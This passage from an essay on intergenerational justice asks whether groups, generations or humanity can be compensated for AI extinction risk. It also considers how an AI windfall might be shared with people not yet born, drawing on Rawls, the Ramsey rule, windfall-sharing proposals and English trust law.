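An example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy fits the second step. The European Commission has suggested that more than a million babies may owe their existence to the Erasmus programme, which sends students to universities abroad. The programme changed which Spaniards and Germans exist, but Spain and Germany would exist without it.

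Suppose the fast route leads to a catastrophe in 2040 that wrecks the courts and universities of Mira's country. In 2100 its ten million citizens earn an average of $46,000 a year. On the slow route, its citizens would have been ten million other people, earning an average of $50,000. Nobody alive in 2100 earns less than they otherwise would have, but the country's income is $40 billion a year lower. If a country can have losses of its own, this is an ordinary loss, and the counterfactual account of harm needs no change. The developer could deduct anything the country gained from having AI early, as it could with the girl in Azerbaijan.

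### Islanders, citizens and generations

Page (1999), in *Intergenerational Justice and Climate Change*, uses this argument to defend a principle of compensation. Brian Barry had argued that a generation that uses up oil or other non-renewable resources must compensate later generations, for instance with better technology, so that they are no worse off than they would have been without the depletion. Page points out that if this principle concerns individuals, it requires almost nothing for people in the distant future because of the non-identity problem.

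Page imagines the elders of a Pacific island meeting towards the end of this century. The sea has covered part of the island and the soil is failing. Most of the islanders have left for the mainland, where they need another language to earn a living, and many old customs have lapsed. If earlier generations had cut their emissions, none of these islanders would have existed, but the island community would have, in much better condition. Page therefore thinks someone can complain on the community's behalf.

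Will Kymlicka values cultures because individuals need one to make meaningful choices. That is a good reason to help people whose culture is collapsing, but, as Charles Taylor objected, it doesn't justify measures to keep a culture alive through indefinitely many future generations. Page sides with Taylor and holds that communities deserve concern in their own right.

He explains how outsiders might owe something to a community, while the philosopher Janna Thompson explains why each generation of members should pass on what it holds to the next. *Janna Thompson's "Identity and Obligation in a Transgenerational Polity"*, from the University of Notre Dame, presents her argument with long extracts. She starts from "lifetime-transcending interests", which concern things that happened before a person's life or may happen after it, such as the fate of grandchildren or a political cause. Thompson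 thinks few people could live a meaningful life without such interests.

People with such interests need successors who will respect their reasonable demands. In one of Thompson's examples, an atheist's aunt wants a Christian burial with her organs intact. The atheist would rather donate the organs, but she also wants her own survivors to honour her wishes about her body, so she has reason to support a practice that protects her aunt's wishes. Citizens have similar reasons to keep their predecessors' agreements and to preserve what earlier generations set aside for later ones. Suppose Mira's government accepts money from the developer in 2042 on behalf of all later citizens. On Thompson's reasoning, the government of 2070 could not simply spend it on its own voters. If the government had itself paid for the fast route, the citizens of 2070 would inherit the debt. But these are mainly obligations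 among members of one society, so they do less to explain why a foreign developer owes the country anything.

The American lawyer Edith Brown Weiss treats humanity as the relevant community. In the United Nations University's *Alternative approaches to intergenerational equity*, she argues that all generations hold the Earth in common, and that each is a trustee for later generations and a beneficiary entitled to use it. A generation that did not know its place in the sequence would want to inherit the planet in at least as good a condition as any earlier generation did. In *Marshalling the Planetary Trust*, she adds that trustees can draw on teachings, shared by nearly all cultures, about relations between generations.

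Brown Weiss holds that generations have these rights as groups, whatever the number and identity of their members. She says that if one generation damages the planet, the next must repair it but can issue bonds to spread the cost over several generations. Her list of acts likely to violate these rights includes producing waste that nobody can confidently contain in space or time. She was writing about natural and cultural heritage, not AI, but a dangerous AI system that nobody could switch off would have much in common with such waste.

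A single generation is poorly suited to hold the claim, because it does not persist through changes in its members. The fast and slow routes would lead to different people being born between 2060 and 2090. Calling both groups "the generation of 2060 to 2090" treats a generation as a role, as Hare does with a couple's child. Humanity would be a better holder of the rights. Brown Weiss comes close to this view when she derives the rights from each generation's place in a human society that extends through time.

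### Can a group lose something when its members don't?

When a football club replaces a 35-year-old striker with a 20-year-old, the team's average age falls, but no player gets younger. The loss of $40 billion a year may likewise make the country poorer without making any of its citizens poorer. Heyd (2024), in *Group (Non) Identity and Historical Justice*, thinks we can analyse how well a group is doing only through the lives of its members, usually by generalising or averaging. If he is right, it is hard to see how a country could have a grievance when none of its citizens has one.

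In reply, *Social groups and normative individualism* accepts individualism as a claim about the foundations of ethics but denies that it must guide every other moral judgement. On this view, a group can be an irreducible subject of concern because of how it affects the future.

A community's claim is most plausible for goods that nobody can have alone, such as a living language or an independent judiciary. When a country's courts collapse, it loses something that a comparison of individual incomes would miss. Its average income is only a fact about the incomes of individuals, so the country has a better complaint about its courts, although nobody knows how to put a price on them.

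For Herstein, the harm is to individuals, who suffer it through a community on which their identity depends. He calls this "constitutive harm" and holds that other gains, including the value of being alive, can't offset it, so the non-identity argument does not apply. On this view, Mira could complain that the fast route destroyed her people's self-government, even though she would not have existed without that route.

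Herstein's argument would not help a citizen who cares little about her nation. It is also unclear why nothing can offset the harm, since people deciding whether to emigrate weigh their attachment to a country against other goods. Heyd draws a distinction that also counts against Herstein. A Jew in nineteenth-century Poland suffered for being Jewish because other people were antisemitic, but his sense of belonging to the Jewish community did not itself harm him.

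The group's loss may also connect to individuals through what Thompson calls lifetime-transcending interests. In 2027, some judges and teachers in Mira's country hope that the institutions they serve will outlast them, and the fast route defeats those hopes. These people were already alive, so they can complain, but the complaint is theirs rather than the country's, and it weakens the further the damage falls beyond their lifetimes.

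### Would it still be the same community?

The argument works only if the group exists on both routes. Page admits that this won't always be true. If a group owes its existence to the policy it complains about, it faces what he calls the "extended non-identity problem". Heyd's clearest example is African Americans, whom slavery created as a group. AI might also create new groups. Suppose several governments collapsed in the 2040s and their citizens founded a new federation. The federation could not complain that the fast route had left it with bad courts, because it would not have existed on the slow route.

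Heyd also argues that a group can survive and still lose its connection with an old wrong. Its narrative identity, its members' understanding of who they are, may change so much that people today belong to the group as it is now, not as it was when the wrong was done. Jewish identity has lasted for millennia, he notes, but that does not mean that Jews today think their expulsion from their land in the first and second centuries calls for compensation. AI could compress centuries of change into decades. If AI systems did nearly all the work and governing by 2070, the citizens of Mira's country might feel little connection with the nation of 2027.

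Page replies that groups are much more robust than individuals. The small delays that change which children are born don't change which nations exist. Even very large changes may not create a different nation. Heyd himself accepts that slavery altered the character of American society without making it a numerically different society. And if the fast route did destroy the nation of 2027, that nation would have suffered the greatest harm possible. It would then be difficult to find someone to collect the payment, though a new state could perhaps inherit the claim, as new states sometimes inherit treaties and debts.

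The larger a community is, the safer its identity usually is. A village might not survive the closure of its only factory, whereas humanity would survive the collapse of every existing state. But humanity is much worse than a village at making decisions.

### Who could act for humanity?

A government can sue, sign agreements and spend money for a nation. Humanity has no government or treasury, but it could still have a claim, just as a baby who can't sue can have a claim that a guardian pursues for her. Brown Weiss proposes appointing a guardian for future generations, either in court or as a public ombudsman. The guardian would represent a generation as a group, so it would not need to know who the members will be.

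A group can also acquire a representative after it has been wronged. In 1951 Jewish organisations from several countries founded the Conference on Jewish Material Claims Against Germany to negotiate for survivors of Nazi persecution, who had no single government. The following year, West Germany agreed to pay 450 million marks to the Conference and three billion to Israel.

Representing humanity would be harder than representing a baby. A baby's guardian acts for one child, but humanity's representative would have to act for the developer's shareholders and the customers who enjoyed its products, as well as the people the developer endangered. The United Nations has the widest membership of any existing body, but its members are states, whose governments answer mainly to people alive now.

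This matters most when the developer offers a settlement. In 2042 the living members could accept a small sum, spend it on themselves and release the developer from everything it owed to later members. Brown Weiss describes customary land law in Ghana to show how a community might prevent this. The community owns the land, and the chief holds it much as a trustee would. Members can use the land but can't dispose of it. One chief described the owner as a vast family, of whom many are dead, a few are living and countless are yet to be born. *Natures Trust Paradigm for a Sustaining Economy* applies a similar rule to crucial natural resources, under which a government holds them for present and future citizens and no legislature can give them away.

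By analogy, humanity's representatives could agree on the size of the payment but could not sell the later members' share. Still, someone must sometimes be able to release the claim, because the developer would have little reason to pay a large sum for a settlement that the next generation could reopen.

### The Waikato settlement

In the 1860s, after invading the Waikato region, New Zealand's colonial government confiscated about 1.2 million acres of Māori land. In the Waikato Raupatu Claims Settlement Act of 1995, which Herstein cites, the Crown apologised and handed over land and money worth NZ$170 million. Everyone who had owned the land in the 1860s was dead by then, but the claimant was Waikato-Tainui, a group of tribes that had existed before the confiscation. No living member therefore had to show that they would have been born if the land had not been confiscated.

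Claims by individuals have been less successful. Herstein describes nine lawsuits in which descendants of American slaves sued large companies over their part in the slave trade and the slave economy. A federal court dismissed the claims, partly because the descendants lacked standing and partly because they sued too late.

A 1946 New Zealand law had promised the tribes annual payments with no end date. Inflation reduced the value of these payments, and the tribes still wanted their land back. The 1995 settlement was meant to be final, but it included a clause entitling them to more money if the total value of the country's Māori settlements later passed NZ$1 billion in 1994 dollars. The total has passed that mark, and the Crown has made further payments. If humanity settled with an AI developer before anyone knew how large the profits would be, a similar clause could protect later members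 from a bad bargain.

Waikato-Tainui had lost land, whereas a community that comes safely through the AI transition has only been at risk. Waikato-Tainui also had recognised leaders and a register of members.

Paying a group may do little for the people who suffered. Waikato-Tainui spent some of the money on scholarships and marae, the meeting places at the centre of Māori communities, but in the late 1990s it also bought into the Auckland Warriors, a professional rugby league team, and lost money. If the developer paid the government of Azerbaijan $20,400 for each citizen, the government might spend it on a stadium, and the girl in the village would have lived with a 2% risk of death and received nothing for it.

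She should not have to depend on her government, because she keeps her own claim when her country acquires one. The country should claim only for losses that no individual can claim, such as the collapse of its courts. That also prevents the developer from paying twice for the same loss.

Mira is in a weaker position. If she has no claim of her own for the 0.8 points of risk from the fast route, she can benefit only as a member of the group. She would have no better claim to the money than her brother, who was never in danger. The developer would be compensating her country or humanity, and she would benefit from that without being compensated for her own risk.

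### Extinction as a risk to the group

Unlike Mira's brother, humanity existed throughout the danger. It had a 2% chance of ending in 2040, and if it had, it would have lost every later generation. The risk to humanity therefore included the loss of members not yet conceived, even though those people were not themselves at risk. The full 2 points count, including the 0.8 points from the fast route, because humanity would also have existed on the slow route. The claim also lasts beyond about 2150, when the last people who lived through the danger have probably died.

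Many people think that the end of a group matters in addition to the deaths it involves. Page appeals to the widespread belief that it is worse for a small indigenous community to die out than for the same number of unrelated people to die. Brown Weiss similarly observes that the law treats the extinction of an entire people as worse than the murder of equally many people from several groups. If the only 5,000 speakers of a language die, their language dies with them, whereas a large nation continues after losing 5,000 residents.

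This gives people who hold Torres's further-loss view a subject that would suffer the further loss, which they lacked before. To calculate a payment that would offset this loss, we can replace *L* in the earlier formula with *G*, the loss to humanity from having no future, not counting the deaths of the people alive at the time.

At $1 million per life, the lives of eight billion people are worth $8,000 trillion. Suppose, arbitrarily, that *G* is a tenth of that, or $800 trillion. With *p* at 2%, the payment to humanity would be about $16 trillion, compared with $163 trillion to individuals for their own risk of death. On the equivalence view, *G* is zero and humanity is owed nothing extra.

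Making humanity the claimant does not settle whether anyone is owed payment for a pure risk. In 2041 humanity is as unharmed as the girl in Azerbaijan, and someone who thinks the girl has lost nothing will say the same about humanity. But if the developer owes the $16 trillion, Mira's brother can share in it, because he belongs to the group that was in danger.

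## How should an AI windfall be divided between present and later generations?

If AI makes the world vastly richer, compensating people for the danger would take only a small part of the new wealth. At a 2% risk of extinction and $1 million per life, the offsetting payments to individuals and to humanity would total about $179 trillion, or 3% of annual output in a $6,000 trillion economy. The rest would be an AI windfall, meaning extremely large profits or economic gains from transformative AI. People in the 2040s would have to decide how much of it to spend and how much to leave for those born later. Mira's brother has no claim of his own to compensation for a danger he never faced, but he could still have a claim to part of the windfall.

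### Rawls's just savings principle

The philosopher John Rawls gave the first systematic account of how much justice requires each generation to save, in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). He asks what rules people would choose for their society from behind a "veil of ignorance", which hides their wealth, talents and social position. When they choose a rule for saving, the veil also hides which generation they belong to, so they might live in a poor farming society or a rich industrial one. They must decide how much each generation should save at each stage of development. Rawls calls the rule they would choose the just savings principle.

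Suppose self-interested people had to choose a rule for saving without knowing which generation they belonged to. A rule of saving nothing would require no sacrifice from them, but they might live late in a long line of generations that had all followed it, and so inherit little. A rule of saving almost everything would give them a large inheritance, but they would have to pass most of it on. Finneron-Burns explains that they would therefore choose a moderate rule.

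Rawls applies his just savings principle to two phases of a society's history. In the accumulation phase, the society does not yet have secure just institutions, so each generation must pass on more than it received. Once those institutions are secure, the society enters a steady state, and justice no longer requires it to add to what it inherited. Each generation must then maintain the institutions and, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, leave at least the equivalent of what it received. Rawls does not think people have to be rich to reach this stage, and he does not want earlier generations to save merely to make later ones richer.

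Suppose AI brings $100 billion to each of two countries. In one, judges take bribes and half the children leave school at eleven. This country is still in the accumulation phase, so it should put much of the money into courts and schools that later generations will inherit. The other country has had honest courts and good schools for a century. It may spend the whole $100 billion on its present citizens, provided it passes on, in good condition, everything it inherited. If AI threatened its courts or elections, it would have to spend whatever was needed to protect them.

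A generous generation could also constrain later ones. If the second country chose to save $50 billion, the next generation would inherit that money and have to pass on the equivalent.

Rawls later changed his assumptions about the people making the choice. In 1971 he supposed that they all belong to one generation and know it. Their decision can't affect what earlier people did, so if they care only about themselves, they have no reason to save. Rawls therefore assumed that they are heads of families who care about their children and grandchildren. He dropped this assumption in *Political Liberalism* (1993), where they look after their own interests but must choose a principle that they would want all earlier generations to have followed. If earlier generations did not follow it, Rawls treats that as a separate problem about what to do when people break the rules.

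Rawls never discusses the non-identity problem, but we can apply his principle without comparing Mira's life with how she would have fared on the slow route. Her claim over the fast route fails on that comparison. His principle requires the adults of her parents' generation to have handed on enough to whoever came next. If they had taken the slow route, other children would have been born, and those children would also have been entitled to just institutions.

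For the same reason, Mira receives a fair share under the principle, not compensation. The amount depends on what just institutions need, regardless of what the developer did to her. Her brother is entitled to as much as she is, although only she lived through the danger. The duty falls on their parents' whole generation, including people who had nothing to do with AI, and it would exist even if AI had been perfectly safe.

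### Who would make the agreement?

Finneron-Burns argues that the non-identity problem arises again when we ask who is behind the veil of ignorance. She considers three answers and rejects them all.

One is Rawls's original answer, a single generation whose members know they will be the first to follow the rule. They will save only if they care about their descendants, and she finds this assumption ad hoc, since Rawls does not let them care about one another. Concern for descendants also protects only the next generation or two. People who love their grandchildren might still accept what the philosopher Brian Barry calls "sleepers", harms that appear only after several generations, such as those from an AI system that was certain to stay harmless until 2150.

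Rawls's later version can be read as a choice by people who know that they will exist but not when. Their decision, however, would affect who is born, so some of them could pick a rule under which they would never have existed, even though they are certain of existing. Parfit compares this certainty with choosing a principle that would greatly disadvantage women when we already know that we are men.

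Trustees could choose a rule on behalf of whoever comes to exist. Finneron-Burns objects that the trustees would not have to live under the rule themselves, so they might accept risks for other people that they would refuse for themselves. If we assume they are too responsible to do this, they become impartial spectators, and Rawls rejects the view that justice is whatever an impartial spectator would approve.

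The remaining answer is to include everyone who might ever exist, without telling them whether they will. Finneron-Burns doubts that merely possible people can want anything. Drawing on the philosopher Tim Mulgan, she also argues that even if they could, they would make extreme choices. Any large population is likely to include someone whose life is not worth living, so very cautious people might choose a rule that led to human extinction. If every life were sure to be worth living, they might choose the largest possible population to improve their chances of existing, and so arrive at the repugnant conclusion.

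Her objections are strong against the idea that a just rate of saving is whatever rate everyone affected would agree to. They are weaker against the condition Rawls added in 1993, because people can apply it without imagining a meeting of generations. A government that wanted to spend the whole windfall on its own voters could ask whether it would have wanted the government of 1950 to do the same. But the answer would probably rule out only the worst behaviour, and it would not settle whether to save 5% of the windfall or 15%.

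Cormack also rejects a contract among all generations, but tries to save the rest of Rawls's method. He appeals to indirect reciprocity, in which each generation repays what it received from the one before by providing for the one after. This explains why people who can never repay us might still have a claim to part of what we produce.

### Can saving too much be unjust?

Rawls allows a steady-state society to save more than justice requires. Frédéric Gaspart and Axel Gosseries reject this in *Are Generational Savings Unjust?* (2007), based on another of Rawls's principles. The difference principle allows inequalities only if they benefit the worst-off members of society as much as possible. A generation that can pass on more than it inherited has a surplus, which it could use to help its own worst-off members. If it saves the surplus instead, it makes later people richer at the expense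 of its own poor.

Suppose a country's poorest million people live on $5,000 a year. AI brings in an extra $1 billion a year, beyond what the country needs to maintain its inheritance, and will bring in as much for every later generation. If each generation gives this money to its own poorest million, the poorest in every generation will have $6,000 a year. If the present generation saves the money instead, later people may have more than $6,000, but today's poorest will still have $5,000. The worst-off people across all generations would then be poorer than they needed to be.

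Finneron-Burns notes that asking poor early generations to save for richer later ones seems contrary to the spirit of Rawls's theory, which gives priority to the worst-off. But applying his difference principle between generations might require no saving at all, and then a poor society could never build just institutions. Rawls therefore gave saving its own principle, which justifies sacrifices while a society is saving to build those institutions, but not a fund that makes people richer once they are secure.

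The argument is weaker if the windfall comes only once. Suppose the same country receives a single payment of $30 billion, and each generation lasts thirty years. If the present generation spends everything, its poorest million people will each have an extra $1,000 a year, and the next generation's poorest will have nothing extra. The present generation could instead spend $19.3 billion and invest $10.7 billion at 2% a year after inflation. The investment would grow to $19.3 billion in thirty years, so the poorest million in both generations would each have about $640 a year more.

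The argument also does not count against saving to pay a debt. If a developer owes people $2.7 billion in 2080 for faults in its systems, the money it sets aside for them is not a surplus. Except perhaps in an emergency, it would be odd to say that the developer wronged the poor of 2042 by keeping money it owed to others. The developer should therefore provide for its debts before anyone divides the rest.

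### When would the money do most good?

Economists usually approach saving by asking how much good a dollar would do at different times. In 1928 Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge philosopher and mathematician, published a utilitarian model of how much a society should save. The formula now known as the Ramsey rule gives the yearly rate at which to discount later benefits:

*r* = δ + η*g*

Here *r* is the discount rate and *g* is the yearly growth in consumption per person. η (eta) measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people become richer. If η is 1.5, an extra dollar does about 35% as much good for someone twice as rich. The remaining term, δ (delta), is a discount that applies even without growth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Ramsey and Rawls shared Parfit's objection to discounting people's well-being merely because they live later. A small δ can still reflect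 the chance that extinction will leave nobody to benefit.

If δ is 0.1%, η is 1.5 and consumption grows by 2% a year, the discount rate is 0.1% + 1.5 × 2% = 3.1%. A dollar of benefit in thirty years then counts for $1 divided by 1.031³⁰, or about 40 cents today. If AI raises growth to 10% a year, the rate is 15.1%, and the same dollar counts for about 1.5 cents. People would be 17 times as rich by then, so an extra dollar would benefit them much less.

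This case for spending an AI windfall soon also depends on what the money could earn. At 5% a year after inflation, a dollar grows to $4.32 in thirty years. If consumption grows by 2% a year, that later sum is worth $1.73 today, so waiting is better. If consumption grows by 10% a year, it is worth only 6 cents, and the fund would have to earn 15.1% a year to make waiting worthwhile. Investors might earn that much in an economy transformed by AI, especially if they owned the companies responsible, so fast growth does not by itself favour spending now.

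The growth rate used must also be that of the recipients' own incomes. World output could grow by 10% a year while some people became no richer, or even poorer. The table shows how much a dollar given in thirty years is worth, depending on how the recipients' incomes change, relative to a dollar given today to people who now have the recipients' starting incomes.

| What happens to the recipients' incomes over thirty years | Value today of a dollar paid to them then |
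|---|---|
| They grow by 10% a year | 1.5 cents |
| They grow by 2% a year | 40 cents |
| They stay the same | 97 cents |
| They fall by 1% a year | $1.53 |
| 95% chance of 10% growth, 5% chance of a fall to a quarter of today's level | 40 cents |
| 95% chance of 10% growth, 5% chance of a fall to a tenth of today's level | $1.55 |

If a few shareholders own the AI companies and keep almost all the gains, people in the Azerbaijani girl's village may have the same incomes in 2070 as in 2040. A dollar given to the village in 2070 would then do nearly as much good as one given in 2040, so a fund that earns even 1% a year would do more good by waiting. If AI also took away the villagers' work, a dollar in 2070 would do more good than one in 2040 even if the fund earned nothing. But giving the villagers part of the companies in 2040 may be a better response to concentrated ownership than waiting,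 because they would share in the growth from the start.

The risk of catastrophe raises the value of a later dollar, because an extra dollar is worth much more to someone who has lost nearly everything. A 5% chance that incomes fall to a quarter of today's level raises that value from 1.5 cents to 40 cents, even though a boom remains far more likely. The risk of extinction lowers the value, because nobody would be left to spend the money. With 2% growth, raising the yearly chance of extinction from 0.1% to 1% would reduce the value of a later dollar from 40 cents to 31 cents.

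All this supports holding some money as insurance for later people in case AI leaves them poor. It gives much less support to a fund that pays everybody in a rich future. The insurance would also have to keep its value if AI did make people poor. A fund that held only shares in AI companies might be worthless just when people needed the money.

Like other impersonal principles, the Ramsey rule avoids the non-identity problem but gives later people no claim to the money. If the calculation favours spending everything in 2042, they have no grounds for complaint under the rule.

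### Who would share in the wealth?

Several writers have proposed ways to spread the gains from AI or argued that people are entitled to share in them. They focus mostly on people left out because of poverty or where they live, and it is less clear how people born later would benefit.

O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020), in *The Windfall Clause*, propose that AI companies sign a binding promise to donate part of any extraordinary profits. They suggest an indicative threshold of 1% of the world's annual economic output, which would have been $810 billion in 2017. Companies would sign before any of them had earned that much. Because such profits are unlikely, the promise would cost each company little in expectation, which helps to make it lawful for American directors to sign. The companies would be slightly like Rawls's parties, since none would know whether it would be the winner, but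 people born later would not take part in the agreement.

O'Keefe and colleagues want the money to benefit humanity broadly. Their summary emphasises compensating people who lose their jobs through no fault of their own, reducing inequality and helping the most vulnerable through the transition. These uses mainly concern people alive while AI changes the economy. The broader aim could include later generations, but it does not require setting anything aside for them.

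Suppose a company makes $2 trillion in a year and donates half of everything above $810 billion. Its donation of $595 billion would give each of eight billion people about $74. If someone invested the money at 2% a year after inflation and paid out only the returns, each person would receive about $1.50 a year, and so would everyone born later if the population stayed the same. Those payments would take fifty years to add up to $74. Both schemes would benefit humanity broadly, but the first would leave nothing for people born later.

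Taking such a large share of profits could also harm later people. If a project returned 20% and the company lost a quarter of its profits to tax and half to the clause, investors would keep only 5%. They might decide not to fund the project, and later generations would not inherit what it would have produced. This is a reason to take less from investment, but not to leave all the gains with shareholders.

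Governments could collect the money instead, through taxes or, as Singapore and Abu Dhabi do, by owning investments. Nayebi (2025), in *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?*, calculates when AI could pay for a US public transfer equal to 11% of national income. The government might pay it as a basic income, a tax credit or a dividend from a sovereign wealth fund (a state-owned investment fund). If the government captures about 15% of the income that AI earns for owners of capital, AI could fund the transfer once it makes machines about 5.6 times as productive as they were before AI at the tasks they can do. If the government captures a third, 3.2 times would be enough.

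Nayebi does not propose a particular fund or specify who the recipients should be. The calculation also compares one year's income from AI with the same year's payments, so it includes nothing for people born later. If the government set aside another 5% of national income every year for them, the total would be 16%, and the productivity level needed would rise from 3.2 times to 4.1 times on Nayebi's formula.

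Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, would share the windfall through private ownership. One or more companies would develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), here meaning AI capable enough to transform the economy, under government regulation. People all over the world, foreign governments and pension funds could buy shares in these companies. Charities could hold shares for people too poor to buy any, and Bostrom hopes that organisations whose mission is to benefit all of humanity would own a significant portion.

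He compares this with an American government project, using the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is 0 if everyone owns the same amount and close to 1 if one person owns everything. He estimates that the coefficient for ownership of the world's shares is roughly 0.90 to 0.92. If the United States owned the project and every American had an equal stake, it would be about 0.96, because nearly 96% of the world's people would have nothing. He admits that poor countries would have little influence under his model, but thinks more inclusive schemes may have little chance of adoption.

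These figures count only people who are alive. If everyone alive had an equal stake, and we added an equal number of people born later who owned nothing, the coefficient would rise from 0 to 0.5. Some later people would still gain, by inheriting shares or benefiting from taxes on the profits. But what they inherited would depend on their families' wealth. Mira's brother might receive shares from his parents, while the children of the girl in Azerbaijan might receive none. A charity could hold shares for people not yet born, but the model does not guarantee that any charity would.

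The reason for sharing the benefits has also changed. Bostrom and his co-authors argued in 2020 that the girl should receive some of the benefits because she bears the risk. Under open investment, she receives a return only if she, or someone acting for her, has paid for a share.

In *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology*, Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026) make the central claim that everyone is entitled to benefit materially from advanced technology, even those who did nothing to develop it, and should not have to pay to be included. They support this with facts about the present, such as that one person in ten lives on less than $3 a day. As stated, the claim does not specify whether "everyone" includes people not yet conceived, and some of the arguments for it apply to such people better than others do.

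An argument from human rights gives later people a claim to the windfall only while they lack the minimum of food, healthcare and education owed to everyone. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh add that this minimum may rise as technology makes better health and schooling easier to provide. Their argument from beneficence has no such limit, though the Ramsey rule suggests it will usually favour giving to today's poor over richer people in the future.

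Another argument is that it is unfair for people's lives to depend so heavily on the luck of where they are born. The same reasoning applies to when they are born, since people do not choose that either. If AI makes each generation richer than the last, the people with the worst luck are those alive now, so the argument favours them. It favours later generations only if AI leaves them worse off than people today.

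Another of their arguments appeals to a "global tree of knowledge", the shared practice through which people have built up what they know. Of their arguments, this one extends most naturally to later generations. AI companies depend on mathematics, science and writing by people who died long ago. If the companies cannot claim all the credit for what they inherited, it is hard to see why only people who happen to be alive in 2042 should have a claim to the windfall.

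Gabriel and Kasirzadeh begin with two inventions that illustrate a difference between sharing knowledge and sharing money. In the early 1600s the Chamberlens, a family of London barber-surgeons, developed forceps that could save mothers and babies in difficult births. They kept the design secret for more than three generations, so many women who might have benefited had not been born when the family first hid it. In 1959 Volvo let other manufacturers use its three-point seat belt for free, and the design still protects people born decades later.

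Developers could spend part of a windfall on research on vaccines, crops or safer AI systems and publish the results. Money that people spend in 2042 is not available in 2100, but people in 2100 could still use these results, just as drivers can use a seat belt design however many people used it before them. The poorest people alive would then not have to give up their share for later generations to benefit.

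## Can compensation be held in trust for people not yet born?

Money needs an owner, unlike published research, which can help people for centuries without one. If a developer sets money aside in 2042 for people who will be born in 2060, somebody has to hold it for eighteen years without spending it. The usual legal arrangement is a trust, in which trustees own property but must use it for the benefit of someone else, the beneficiary.

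### Naming a beneficiary before she exists

Suppose that in 2028 the developer gives $10 million to three trustees, who are to divide it in 2050 among the children born in Mira's town between 2030 and 2035. The trustees are the legal owners, so they open the bank account in their own names and decide which shares to buy. But they aren't allowed to spend the money on themselves, and if they do, a beneficiary can sue to make them put it back. If a trustee goes bankrupt, his creditors have no right to the trust's money.

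The developer's creditors usually have no right to money held in trust, provided the developer was solvent when it gave the money away. This makes a trust much safer than a promise. If the developer had only promised to pay the children in 2050 and then went bankrupt in 2040, the children would have to share whatever was left with its banks and suppliers.

The trustees don't need to know in 2028 who the children will be. The Ministry of Justice's explanatory notes to the *Perpetuities and Accumulations Act 2009*, an English statute on trusts, give the examples of gifts "to my first great-great-grandchild" and "to the first person to land on Mars". Nobody can claim the money until somebody fits the description, but the trustees must look after it from the first day. Kumar's speeding driver similarly owes care to whoever happens to be on the pavement.

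A trust can fail because it describes its beneficiaries too broadly. In the 1980s an English court refused to uphold a trust for the inhabitants of West Yorkshire because it thought a trust for about 2.5 million people was unworkable. A trust for all ten billion people alive in 2100 would have 4,000 times as many beneficiaries. A developer that wanted to benefit everyone would probably have to use a charity, or persuade a government to create a fund by statute.

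### How long can the money wait?

English judges developed the rule against perpetuities at the end of the seventeenth century to stop one generation of a family from controlling how later generations used the family's property. The rule sets a deadline by which a future interest must vest, meaning roughly that somebody must become definitely entitled to it. The original deadline was 21 years after the death of a person who was alive when the gift was made.

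Under that rule, a man could leave money to the first of Anna's children to reach 21, because any child of hers would reach that age, if at all, within 21 years of her death. A gift to the first of her children to become a doctor was void from the start, even if her daughter was already at medical school, because the first to qualify might do so more than 21 years after Anna's death.

The *Perpetuities and Accumulations Act 2009* replaced this deadline with a fixed period of 125 years for most new trusts in England and Wales. It also keeps a "wait and see" rule from 1964, under which a gift fails only once it is clear that nobody can become entitled in time. If some members of a group would become entitled too late, the law normally excludes them and the rest keep the gift.

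Suppose a trust starts in 2042 and pays $1,000 to everyone born in a village when they turn 18. If the period ends in 2167, children born after 2149 cannot collect the money, because they will turn 18 after the period ends.

A 125-year limit on trusts nearly always leaves enough time for compensation. If the danger ends in 2040, everyone with a personal claim for having lived through it will have been conceived by then, and a trust created in 2027 would have until 2152 to pay them. It could also pay someone injured in 2150 by a system that had been harmless until then, but not someone injured in 2160. The limit is a much bigger obstacle to sharing an AI windfall with every later generation.

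Many American states have relaxed or abandoned the rule, partly to compete for trust business. South Dakota abolished it in 1983, and Delaware did so for most property other than land in 1995. Since 2022, Florida has allowed new trusts to last up to 1,000 years. A developer could therefore create a trust in South Dakota with no end date. But a trust that lasted for centuries would bring back the problem that worried the English judges, because trustees in 2442 might still have to follow instructions from 2042 about retraining office workers.

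### Charities and the 21-year limit

Charities can last indefinitely in England. The 2009 Act also lets property pass from one charity to another on a future event, however distant. But if a trust holds money for private individuals first and a charity afterwards, the charity's interest must vest within 125 years.

English law also limits how long most charities can save income. In the 1790s Peter Thellusson left instructions for the income from his large estate to accumulate, so that none of his descendants living at his death could enjoy it. According to the Ministry of Justice, the will caused a public outcry and fears that endless accumulation might concentrate enough private wealth to threaten the power of the Crown. Parliament responded by restricting how long trustees could save income. The 2009 Act removed the restriction for private trusts but limits most charities to 21 years, unless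 a court or the Charity Commission provides otherwise.

If a fund earns 3% a year after inflation, all of it as income, $1 billion grows to $1.86 billion in 21 years and to $40 billion in 125 years. A private trust could save about twenty times as much for people born in the 2160s as a charity that had to start spending its income after 21 years. The difference would be smaller if most of the return came from rising share prices, since the 21-year limit applies only to income.

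The choice between a charity and a private trust also affects what the recipients can demand. A beneficiary of a private trust can sue for her share, but a hungry woman cannot sue a famine charity for a meal. This is because the charity exists for a purpose, and in England the Attorney General and the Charity Commission are mainly responsible for making sure the trustees pursue it. A private trust is therefore better suited to compensation, while a charity is a natural way to carry out a duty of beneficence.

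### Who speaks for the unborn?

Under *Saunders v Vautier* (1841), the beneficiaries of an English trust can end it and divide the money if they are all adults and all agree, whatever the person who created it wanted. A single possible beneficiary who has not been born yet prevents this, because she can't consent.

This protects unborn people but can leave everyone with a badly designed trust. According to the barristers' chambers XXIV Old Buildings (2017), Parliament gave judges the power to approve changes after the House of Lords decided in *Chapman v Chapman* (1954) that they had little power to do so. Under the UK Parliament's *Variation of Trusts Act 1958*, a court can agree to changes on behalf of "any person unborn", but only if the change would benefit that person and not just the family as a whole.

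The Wills & Trusts Law Reports' *Swan & ors v Gibbs & ors* (2020) describes a difficult case in which a family wanted to remove certain conditional rights to its trusts' capital. Under the old terms, if a man called James had another child before the first of his existing children turned 25, that child would have received such a right. The proposal would remove it. The court still approved the arrangement because it was satisfied that the changes, taken as a whole, would benefit even this hypothetical child. The arrangement also extended the trusts' perpetuity period, according to Oxford University Press' *Variation of trusts*.

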